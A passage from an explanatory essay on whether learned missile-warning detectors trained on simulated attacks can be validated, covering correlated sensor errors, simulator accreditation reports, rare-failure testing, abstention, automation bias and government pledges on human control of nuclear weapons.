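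Now add a second sensor with the same rates, and count an alarm only when both report an attack on the same day. If their errors are independent, they will both raise a false alarm on about one day in 100 million. They will both report 98 of the 100 attacks, so about 99 per cent of the alarms will be real. The improvement disappears if the two sensors share even a modest part of their false alarms:

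| In 100 million days | Attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |

Testers would find it very hard to show that the two sensors share few false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are shared, they would need about 300 false alarms from one sensor, none of them shared by the other. At one false alarm every 27 years, that would take more than 8,000 years. They could lower both detectors' thresholds to collect false alarms faster, then check how often both raise one at the same time. But the weak signals that cause false alarms at a low threshold may differ from the rare events that cause them at a high one.

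The result also depends heavily on *a*. In a severe crisis, an analyst might put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 a day. The same alarm from a single sensor would then indicate a real attack about 91 per cent of the time, provided the false-alarm rate stayed the same. That rate might well rise, because countries often hold exercises and test missiles during a crisis.

### Two sensors trained on one simulator

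The two-sensor calculation is the statistical argument for dual phenomenology. A second kind of sensor works well against natural clutter because clutter rarely affects both kinds in the same way. A sunlit cloud, the usual explanation for the 1983 alarm, doesn't return a radar echo like a warhead's. Radar can pick up an echo from the Moon, but an infrared sensor would find no exhaust plume there.

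It gives less protection against a harmless rocket, because it can only confirm that the rocket exists.

Learned detectors can introduce shared errors even when the sensors have nothing in common. Simulating an infrared satellite requires different physics from simulating a radar, but a developer may use the same scenario program to set the missiles' paths, launch times and decoys for both. If that program sends every space rocket east from a known launch site, both detectors may learn to classify a rocket that flies in any other direction as a missile. When a company launches a satellite south from a new site, both will then report a missile, and each will appear to confirm the other.

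Missed attacks can have a common cause too. If two detectors each missed 1 per cent of attacks independently, both would miss the same attack once in 10,000. If a tenth of each detector's misses came from the same flight path, which the scenario program had left out, both would miss about one attack in 1,000.

Labels could also make the radar detector depend on the satellite software. If analysts used satellite reports to label the radar recordings, the radar detector would learn some of the satellite software's mistakes. It would then agree with the satellite more often than an independent detector would, and the agreement would look like good performance.

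Merging the sensor data in one program, as Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do, could weaken the check further. During training, the program might learn to rely almost entirely on the satellite, which usually detects a launch first. Its single score would then look as if both sensors had confirmed an attack, even if the radar data had barely affected it. Developers can test for this by giving the program satellite data that show an attack and radar data that show an empty sky. They can also keep a separate report from each sensor, so that operators notice when the two disagree.

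### Testing on the simulator that made the training data

Developers usually test a detector on examples kept out of training. If both sets come from the same simulator, the test measures only how well the detector has learned that simulator's version of an attack. Suppose all the launches in every simulated attack happen within two minutes, and the detector learns to use this short burst as its main cue. New simulated attacks will have the same burst, so the detector will pass the test, but it could miss a real attack because an enemy might spread the launches over 20 minutes.

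Running more tests doesn't solve this. The real and simulated detection rates are related by

real rate = simulated rate + *b*,

where *b* is the error that comes from the simulator. If the detector reported 999,900 of a million simulated attacks, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the simulated rate was above 99.98 per cent. Another 99 million attacks would make that estimate about ten times as precise, but they would not change *b*. If *b* could be anything from 0 to −30 percentage points, the real rate could still be as low as 70 per cent.

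The radar experiments with military vehicles had this problem on a smaller scale. One network learned its synthetic examples normally but identified only 20 per cent of the real ones. The researchers could measure *b* because they had real test images. For a mass attack, developers have to estimate *b* indirectly by checking the parts of the simulator that they can compare with reality.

### Checking a simulator against real launches

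Engineers check a simulator through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program calculates what its designers intended. Validation compares its output with real measurements for a stated use. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is good enough for that use, so a simulator accredited for training crews may still be unsuitable for testing a detector.

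To validate a plume model, engineers choose a well-measured launch and enter the missile's type and path and that day's weather. They compare the predicted brightness at each moment with the satellite's readings, allowing for uncertainty in both. Suppose the model predicts 100 units, give or take 10, and the satellite measures 119, give or take 5. The combined uncertainty is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 units. The difference of 19 is about 1.7 times that, so the model passes the common test, which allows a difference of up to twice the combined uncertainty.

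But the model could still be wrong by almost a fifth, an error large enough to halve the detection rate for some faint missiles. A model with a larger stated uncertainty would pass even more easily. Engineers therefore need to decide beforehand how large an error to accept, based on how much it would change the detector's results.

The introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing. It says that live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible, so simulations have to extend them. It calls for continuous validation and for rigorous statistical comparisons between a simulator's predictions and physical tests.

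The Space Force does some of this for SWORD, a simulator that trains its personnel for conflict in space. The service repeatedly compares the digital models with satellites in orbit and with real components connected to a simulated environment. Colonel Corey Klopstein, whose office is responsible for SWORD, stressed that it cannot rely on synthetic data alone, according to Military Times.

### The Pentagon's missile-defence models

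Little is public about how militaries validate simulators for nuclear warning. Missile-defence models are a useful comparison because they simulate enemy missiles and many of the satellites and radars used for warning. They also have to simulate interceptions, which is harder than simulating the detection of a launch, so a warning simulator may have less serious problems than they do.

In its review for 2024, DOT&E called the missile-defence simulations inadequate for operational assessments. Officials had accredited more than 90 per cent of the sensor and defensive-system models used in ground tests, but not the newer models of enemy missiles. A detector's developer would face the same imbalance, because one's own satellite is much easier to measure than an adversary's newest missile.

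DOT&E also found the Army's November 2023 assessment of a new air-defence radar inadequate. The assessment relied solely on a three-day simulated air battle that used unaccredited models, and DOT&E was uncertain whether the results represented reality.

The latest review, DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal year 2025, reports faster accreditation but still finds significant gaps. One is the lack of an accredited model of the Patriot air-defence system. Adversaries were developing missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency could build targets and models to represent them, a problem DOT&E has raised since 2021. Flight tests, ground tests and simulations had all covered too few attack sizes and countermeasures. The agency stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system in 2024 and did not resume funding it in 2025. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess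 the system's effectiveness without such a simulation.

One test in that review involved the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska. In April and May 2025, the Space Force used modelling and simulation to evaluate the radar after an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test. Its review gives no results and doesn't mention machine learning, so the upgrade may be entirely rule-based. Still, the test shows that the US already relies on simulation to evaluate how a warning radar classifies objects.

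GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found related problems in the programme for a new interceptor. It reported that the Missile Defense Agency intended to base major decisions on simulations that did not fully represent how operators planned to use the weapon. Pentagon cost analysts told GAO that the agency would also use these simulations for verification instead of more extensive flight tests. Inadequate simulations could therefore leave some of the most critical questions about the interceptor unanswered. Agency officials generally disagreed that their near-term assessments were at risk, and the Defense Department rejected four of GAO's five recommendations.

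GAO has since closed all five recommendations as implemented. The department ordered the agency to address the modelling risks, and the agency's 2027 budget request roughly tripled planned spending on model development over five years, an increase of about $100 million a year. GAO accepted these orders, plans and budget requests as meeting the intent of its recommendations on modelling. They are progress in management, but they don't show that the simulations now match real flights.

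Better validation depends partly on more realistic flight tests, which provide measurements to compare with the models. DOT&E says the agency often designs its tests to demonstrate one new capability instead. A technical problem during a flight can also leave the validation data incomplete. In fiscal 2024, a new Navy radar tracked two target missiles, but anomalies left gaps in the data engineers needed to validate a detailed simulation.

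Wars have provided some of the data that tests lack. In 2025 the agency analysed how its systems performed in real events, and DOT&E called this analysis highly valuable for improving software and deciding what to add to the tests. American radars tracked Iranian and Houthi missiles in large raids that year. Recordings of those raids could help validate how a simulator represents many missiles at once, but not how it represents a nuclear attack.

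Some parts of a simulation are harder to check. Models of the debris from an interception were still unaccredited in 2024, and DOT&E said that validating them required flight tests with realistic payloads. The Missile Defense Agency can carry out such flights, but engineers have only the recordings from 1958 to 1962 to validate a model of radar interference from high-altitude nuclear explosions.

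### Replaying real backgrounds

Developers can gather evidence about a new detector's false alarm rate by replaying archived recordings through it, instead of waiting years for new ones. If the detector raised no false alarms on ten years of complete recordings, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was below about 30 a century. Developers can also replay the same archive after every software update, so they don't have to start gathering evidence again from nothing.

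Developers have to keep some recordings untouched. If a replay produces three false alarms and the developer adjusts the detector until they disappear, a second run without false alarms is weak evidence, because the developer has fitted the detector to those scenes. Several years of recordings that nobody used for training or adjustment would give a fairer test. Operators can then run the detector silently beside the existing software, which adds new evidence each year.

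The archive must contain the raw images, including those that the old software ignored. Developers also have to assume that future backgrounds will resemble past ones. They can use hybrid data made from the recordings to test whether real clutter hides a simulated missile, but the detection rate still depends on how well they simulated the missile.

### A simulator built by another team

A separate team can build a simulator for testing only, with its own code, scenarios and assumptions. If a detector finds 99 per cent of attacks in the training simulator but only 80 per cent in the test simulator, it has probably learned something specific to the training simulator. The testers should report the score without releasing the scenes, because the developer could otherwise train on them.

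A high score on both simulators would show that the detector's success doesn't depend on one team's choices. It would be stronger evidence if the teams' errors were independent, but experience with software suggests they often aren't. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same program for a simplified anti-missile system. The programs were very reliable individually, but in a million tests, several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

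Knight and Leveson's programmers worked from one specification, and two simulator teams might similarly work from one intelligence estimate of an enemy's missiles. If the estimate gave the wrong burn time, both simulators would contain the same mistake, so a detector could perform worse in a real attack than on either simulator. Requiring one team to use a different estimate would provide a better check, although that team would still have no real attack to compare its scenarios with.

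### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. If a detector fails in one scene in 10 million, testers need about 30 million random scenes for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. They can search faster with an algorithm that changes the Sun angle, cloud height or launch timing step by step and keeps the changes that bring the detector closer to a mistake. Aviation researchers have used this approach to find near-collisions in simulated tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

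Testers can also generate the dangerous scenes more often than they would occur naturally and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If *p*(*θ*) is the natural probability of settings *θ* and *q*(*θ*) is their probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is the average of

failure(*θ*) × *p*(*θ*) / *q*(*θ*),

where failure(*θ*) is 1 if the detector fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a certain alignment of Sun and cloud occurs in one scene in a million, but makes up half of the test scenes. If the detector fails in 20 per cent of the scenes with the alignment, those failures contribute two in 10 million to its natural failure rate. A few thousand test scenes would be enough to estimate this.

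DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, recommends representing enemy missiles with "parametric" threats, whose properties testers can change to explore possible variations quickly and methodically.

Finding a failure proves that the detector has a weakness in that simulated scene, and engineers can check the scene against physics or a real recording. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because the algorithm may have searched in the wrong places and can vary only the settings that the simulator includes. Estimating the failure rate also requires *p*(*θ*). Weather records can provide it for clouds, and geometry can for the Sun, but there is no record of how often an enemy would choose each plan of attack.

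### Detectors that abstain

A detector can also have a third possible answer besides "missile" and "not a missile". When a recording differs too much from its training data, it abstains and passes the recording to a person. To set the threshold, developers can give an unfamiliarity score to each of *n* ordinary recordings that they kept out of training. If a new recording comes from the same conditions, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is at most

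1 / (*n* + 1).

With 9,999 recordings, that rate is one in 10,000. If a sensor records 100,000 harmless spots a day, its operators would receive about ten of them, which seems manageable.

This limits how often the detector abstains on familiar recordings. Unfamiliar recordings may still score too low for it to abstain, just as the image models rated house numbers as normal. Developers can test for this by leaving one type of missile out of the training data and checking how often the detector abstains on real recordings of it. If it abstained on all of 59 independent launches, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would abstain on at least 95 per cent of launches of that type. They would still have to assume that a nuclear attack would stand out as clearly as that missile did.

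Abstention also complicates the two-sensor rule. If the satellite detector reports a missile and the radar detector abstains, the system has to treat the abstention as a confirmation, a denial or a missing report. Treating it as a denial could block a real alarm, and treating it as a confirmation would let one sensor raise an alarm alone. Test results that leave out abstentions can also be misleading. A detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time when it answers, but abstains on half of real missiles, identifies only about half of them.

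In a large attack, most of the recordings could be unfamiliar to the detector, and it might abstain on nearly all of them. Its operators would then know that the sensors were recording something unusual, but they would have only minutes to work out what it was themselves, without ever having seen a real attack.

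## What should detectors trained this way be trusted to do?

No test can establish how well a detector would recognize a large nuclear attack, but militaries must still decide which warning tasks to give it. Some analysts want to keep neural networks, the type of learned program behind most modern AI, out of critical nuclear systems for now. Others expect learned detectors to reduce false alarms, which older software has raised several times. The two sides make different assumptions about the available data and often have different tasks in mind.

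### A false barrage in 2029

Alice Saltini, who later co-wrote the primer on nuclear command systems, called for a moratorium in an essay for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, before a 2023 meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She opens with an imagined war between the United States and China over Taiwan. For four years, the United States has relied on a deep-learning detector that was trained on synthetic data and has correctly detected every test launch. The detector then reports a barrage of JL-3 missiles, which China launches from submarines. An operator reviews the report but has no time for further checks, and the United States decides to counterattack.

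There were no missiles. Nobody can work out why the detector was wrong, though some suspect a routine submarine drill combined with unusual atmospheric conditions.

Saltini argues that all nine nuclear-armed states should keep neural networks out of critical nuclear command systems until they understand and can manage the risks. They could continue to use their existing rule-based software. She says neural networks are opaque, so operators can't check how they reached a result. They can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, and opponents can corrupt their training data or design inputs that fool them. She adds that real examples are scarce, so the training data would be largely synthetic, which makes confident errors and tampering more dangerous.

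Real data is scarce for large attacks, but not for everything an early-warning system has to detect. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, points out that there are extensive records of launches of older ballistic missiles, though newer models may require simulation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that algorithms for detecting missile launches would need simulated training data because there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, but that reason applies only to detectors that must also declare an attack.

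The detector's record in the scenario is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Its success on test launches shows that it rarely missed single missiles, but its fatal error was a false alarm. Four years without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the average rate was below about one every 16 months in mostly peacetime conditions.

The scenario is less convincing about what happens after the alarm. A missile fired from waters near China would take roughly half an hour to reach the American mainland, which should give ground radars time to look for it. The United States requires a second sensor to confirm an attack. For the disaster to follow, this check would have to fail or officers would have to skip it. The same disaster could begin with a rule-based system, like the one that reported five missiles in 1983.

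Saltini gives two different conditions for ending the moratorium. In one passage she wants it to last until neural networks are "fully explainable", which may never happen. Even a full explanation would not supply the missing data, because an engineer could understand exactly how a detector recognizes a simulated barrage without knowing whether a real one would look the same. In a later passage she would accept either robust criteria for using the networks or substantial improvements in how reliable and interpretable they are. States could meet this second condition much sooner for some tasks than for others.

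Her precedent is the moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States began in 1992. American scientists turned to computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments, which made it easier for the government to support a test-ban treaty. But those scientists could check their simulations against data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, whereas nobody can check a simulated attack against a real one. A moratorium on neural networks would also be harder to verify, because seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent but not the software a warning centre uses.

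### What data would better warning need?

Supporters of AI-assisted warning mostly claim that it would be faster and more accurate. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI can recognize patterns faster and analyse data more thoroughly than people, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, summarize the optimists' view that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Their experiments were about threats to launch nuclear weapons automatically, so they didn't test this view.

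Developers could test the claim about false alarms without simulated attacks, by replaying archived backgrounds through the old software and a learned detector. They could test the claim about time by comparing how soon each system reports real launches. Suppose the old rule requires a spot to pass a test in five images in a row, taken ten seconds apart, and a harmless spot passes each test one time in ten. If the results were independent, one harmless spot in 100,000 would cause a false report. Requiring only three images would save 20 seconds but produce 100 times as many false reports.

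If a learned detector lowered the chance of a harmless spot passing each test from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, it could save the 20 seconds without raising more false alarms. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a cloud that looks like a missile in one image is likely to look like one in the next. Twenty seconds is also a small part of a half-hour flight. Combining reports from different sensors more quickly might save more time.

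Extra time helps only if leaders use it to think. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a February 2026 discussion in which participants warned that faster systems can leave less time for judgment, communication and correction. One panellist argued that the slowness of human diplomacy can help prevent escalation.

The claim about missed attacks is the hardest to support because no real recordings of the largest attacks exist. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The 32 experts they interviewed frequently said that more sensors and better ways of combining data could make warnings more reliable, but the report says that these benefits would require synthetic data.

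One interviewee urged great care in developing, validating and using such data. Shaw and colleagues suggest setting standards for it, which rival countries could also discuss in talks on reducing nuclear risks. In principle, two countries could compare how they validate a simulator without revealing what their satellites can detect.

Another proposal is to have several distinct models vote on a warning. If three models each raised a false alarm in one case in 1,000, and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong together in about three cases in a million. If all three shared a tenth of their false alarms, the figure would rise to about 100 in a million. Models trained on the same simulated attacks could easily share that many errors.

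Messmer warns that little data exists on nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises might misread the signals. This warning applies most strongly to software that interprets a crisis, while the benefits she hopes for come largely from processing sensor data faster.

Austin Long, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, is more confident. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' report, he says AI could assess possible attacks faster by combining infrared and radar data with records of past launches. He considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's semi-automated process, but gives no figures for either. The report's summary of the discussion, however, says that using AI to combine early-warning data may increase the risk of an accidental error.

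Comparing AI with the existing system is fair, since the existing system also makes mistakes. But Long would also add intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols, which is harder to learn from because there are no records of how a country's forces behave before a large nuclear attack, only records from exercises and from crises that ended without one. If the program treated high readiness as a sign of attack, a false sensor signal during an exercise could look more convincing.

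### Filters, rankings and alarms

A compromise is to keep using rule-based software to raise the alarm and give learned detectors narrower tasks, such as filtering out clutter. Engineers could then trace a false alarm to a particular rule, and developers could test the filter on real clouds, fires and launches.

A filter can still cause a missed attack. If it keeps 98 per cent of real missiles, and the rules detect 99 per cent of those it keeps, the whole system detects about 97 per cent. If a new type of missile resembles clutter, the filter might remove all missiles of that type before the rules could examine them. A safer design would mark spots as probable clutter instead of deleting them, and a separate rule would report any spot that was bright enough and moving fast enough, even if it was marked.

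How cautious the filter should be depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a spot is a missile, *M* the cost of discarding a real missile and *F* the cost of keeping a harmless spot. It makes sense to keep the spot when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If discarding a missile is 10,000 times as bad as making an analyst look at a cloud, the filter should keep any spot with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being a missile. If the filter overestimates that chance for some clouds, the main harm is that analysts waste time on them. With an alarm about a mass attack, a false alarm and a missed attack could both be catastrophic, and nobody has the data to check the estimated chance that an attack is real.

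| Role | Cost of an error | Real data for checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting background | Extra work if it keeps clutter; a missed launch if it deletes a missile | Years of background and thousands of launches |
| Ranking signals for an analyst | Delay if a real launch is low on the list | The same, plus analysts' findings about each signal |
| Classifying a single launch | Wrong missile type or target area; possibly a needless alert | Many space launches and regional missiles; few long-range missiles |
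| Declaring a mass attack | Possibly a nuclear war started by mistake, or no warning of a real attack | None |

Learned detectors are best trusted with sorting and ranking signals, provided that the original signals remain available. It is harder to say whether they should be trusted to classify a single launch. A detector could eventually be trusted to recognize a common space rocket, but there may be too few real examples to trust it to identify a particular type of intercontinental missile. In that case it could report a rocket of unknown type and leave further identification to analysts.

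The case against letting a learned detector declare a mass attack is much stronger. Rule-based software hasn't faced a real mass attack either, but engineers can test the parts of its alarm separately. For example, a rule might require ten different tracks, each confirmed by both satellite and radar. Engineers could test the tracking and confirmation on real launches, though not how the parts would work together while nuclear explosions were disrupting the sensors. A learned detector that judges the whole scene at once would depend much more on what its simulated attacks looked like.

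The Federation of American Scientists proposes a special testing regime for AI in nuclear systems. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organizations took part in its discussion, but they don't necessarily endorse the proposals individually. Each use of AI would have its own tests, covering reliability, false alarms, deliberate attempts to fool the system, cybersecurity, and loss of accuracy as conditions change. The tests would also measure how well people and the software perform together in realistic conditions. Tests for a mass attack would still have to rely on simulations.

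The report recommends starting with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance, anomaly detection and an initial sorting of images. It also recommends that agencies guard against "function creep", in which a tool gradually takes on more sensitive work. For example, a program's scores might at first only set the order in which an analyst reviews signals. Later, the same scores might appear on a commander's screen as the probability of an attack, although nobody had tested them for that purpose. The report proposes requiring a new review, new tests and new authorization for such a change.

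### Would a human reviewer catch the mistake?

People tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. So a human check on an AI's output, which officials often promise in response to doubts about AI, may not catch its errors.

Automation bias contributed to two deadly accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Army crews using Patriot, an air- and missile-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. According to Horowitz and colleagues, people made the final decision to fire both times but trusted the incorrect signals. Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot force, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

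That trust was especially dangerous because Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles. A nuclear warning crew could face the reverse problem, because its procedures and habits would have formed during years of harmless launches.

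Flight-simulator experiments from around the same time found similar behaviour. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the key events. Students with a highly reliable aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the same events when it failed to alert them. Many also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted both their training and instruments they knew were accurate.

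A newer experiment suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make automation bias worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public who were not under the time pressure of a nuclear warning, so the study is only indirect evidence about warning crews. It still suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than thorough training.

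A good record on ordinary launches can create trust that a detector hasn't earned for an attack. Suppose it has reported 10,000 single launches and been right about 9,990 of them. When it reports a mass attack for the first time, its operator may assume that the report is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. But that figure is

P(correct | single-launch report),

and the operator needs

P(correct | mass-attack report).

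The record contains no cases from which to estimate the second figure. Scharre described this danger in his comparison with self-driving cars.

According to Horowitz, people typically trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, until their trust eventually matches its real performance. That adjustment requires feedback, which crews would get every week on reports of space launches but might never get on reports of mass attacks. Their trust in reports of mass attacks could therefore stay wrong indefinitely.

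Reviewers can also trust a detector too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite research showing that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after seeing each make an error. A crew might dismiss a correct warning after one well-known false alarm.

A reviewer is most useful when they have information the detector doesn't. Petrov, for example, knew that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. That knowledge might not help with a detector trained on realistic simulated attacks, because its false alarms could show hundreds of missiles in a believable pattern. The operator in Saltini's scenario has this problem.

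Human review would therefore work better if crews could see the original data from each sensor and had the time and authority to disagree. Messmer cites reports that operators of Israel's Lavender, a system for identifying military targets, had too little time to verify its recommendations. If a nuclear warning officer had 30 seconds to approve a detector's report, the review might add little protection.

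Crews can practise disagreeing with the software. Horowitz and colleagues report that Patriot operators now train on scenarios like those of 2003. At airports, software inserts pictures of imaginary weapons among the X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert. Showing simulated attacks on live nuclear warning screens could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979, so this training would need separate equipment.

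Rautenbach recommends giving leaders more time to decide, regardless of what software they use. Countries could move away from launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before an incoming attack lands, or make their silo-based missiles slower to launch. Critics say that an attack could destroy those missiles in their silos, and that rivals might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. But with more time, leaders could wait for other evidence before acting on a detector's report.

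### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Horowitz quotes this pledge and cites a paper on responsible nuclear practices that the United States, Britain and France submitted to a treaty conference that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

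The word "informing" in the American pledge could cover early warning, since a warning informs the president's decision. But the pledge doesn't specify which software is critical or what the human has to do. An officer might count as being in the loop after glancing at a detector's report and pressing a button to confirm it.

Congress also declared, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects the launch decision more clearly than the information used to make it.

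Horowitz lists China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as countries that have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. In an interview in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call China's 2024 commitment a valuable first step but say much work remains. They also say the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

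In ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss the agreement with China. According to its introduction, the agreement is "only the starting point" and AI is starting to enter nuclear command and early-warning systems. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that promises of human control have drawn attention away from AI that predicts launches. Such predictions rest on even less real data than launch detection does, and acting on one could mean attacking first.

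A country could keep all these promises and still let a learned detector select which signals its officers see. The promises don't limit the share of synthetic training data, set a maximum false-alarm rate or guarantee a minimum time for human review.

Horowitz suggests that countries could negotiate an agreement on human involvement in early-warning systems, which might begin to fill that gap. He also proposes a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous incidents between the two navies. If countries used it to exchange details of false alarms, developers could learn from mistakes they would otherwise never hear about. But countries would have to reveal weaknesses in their own warning systems.
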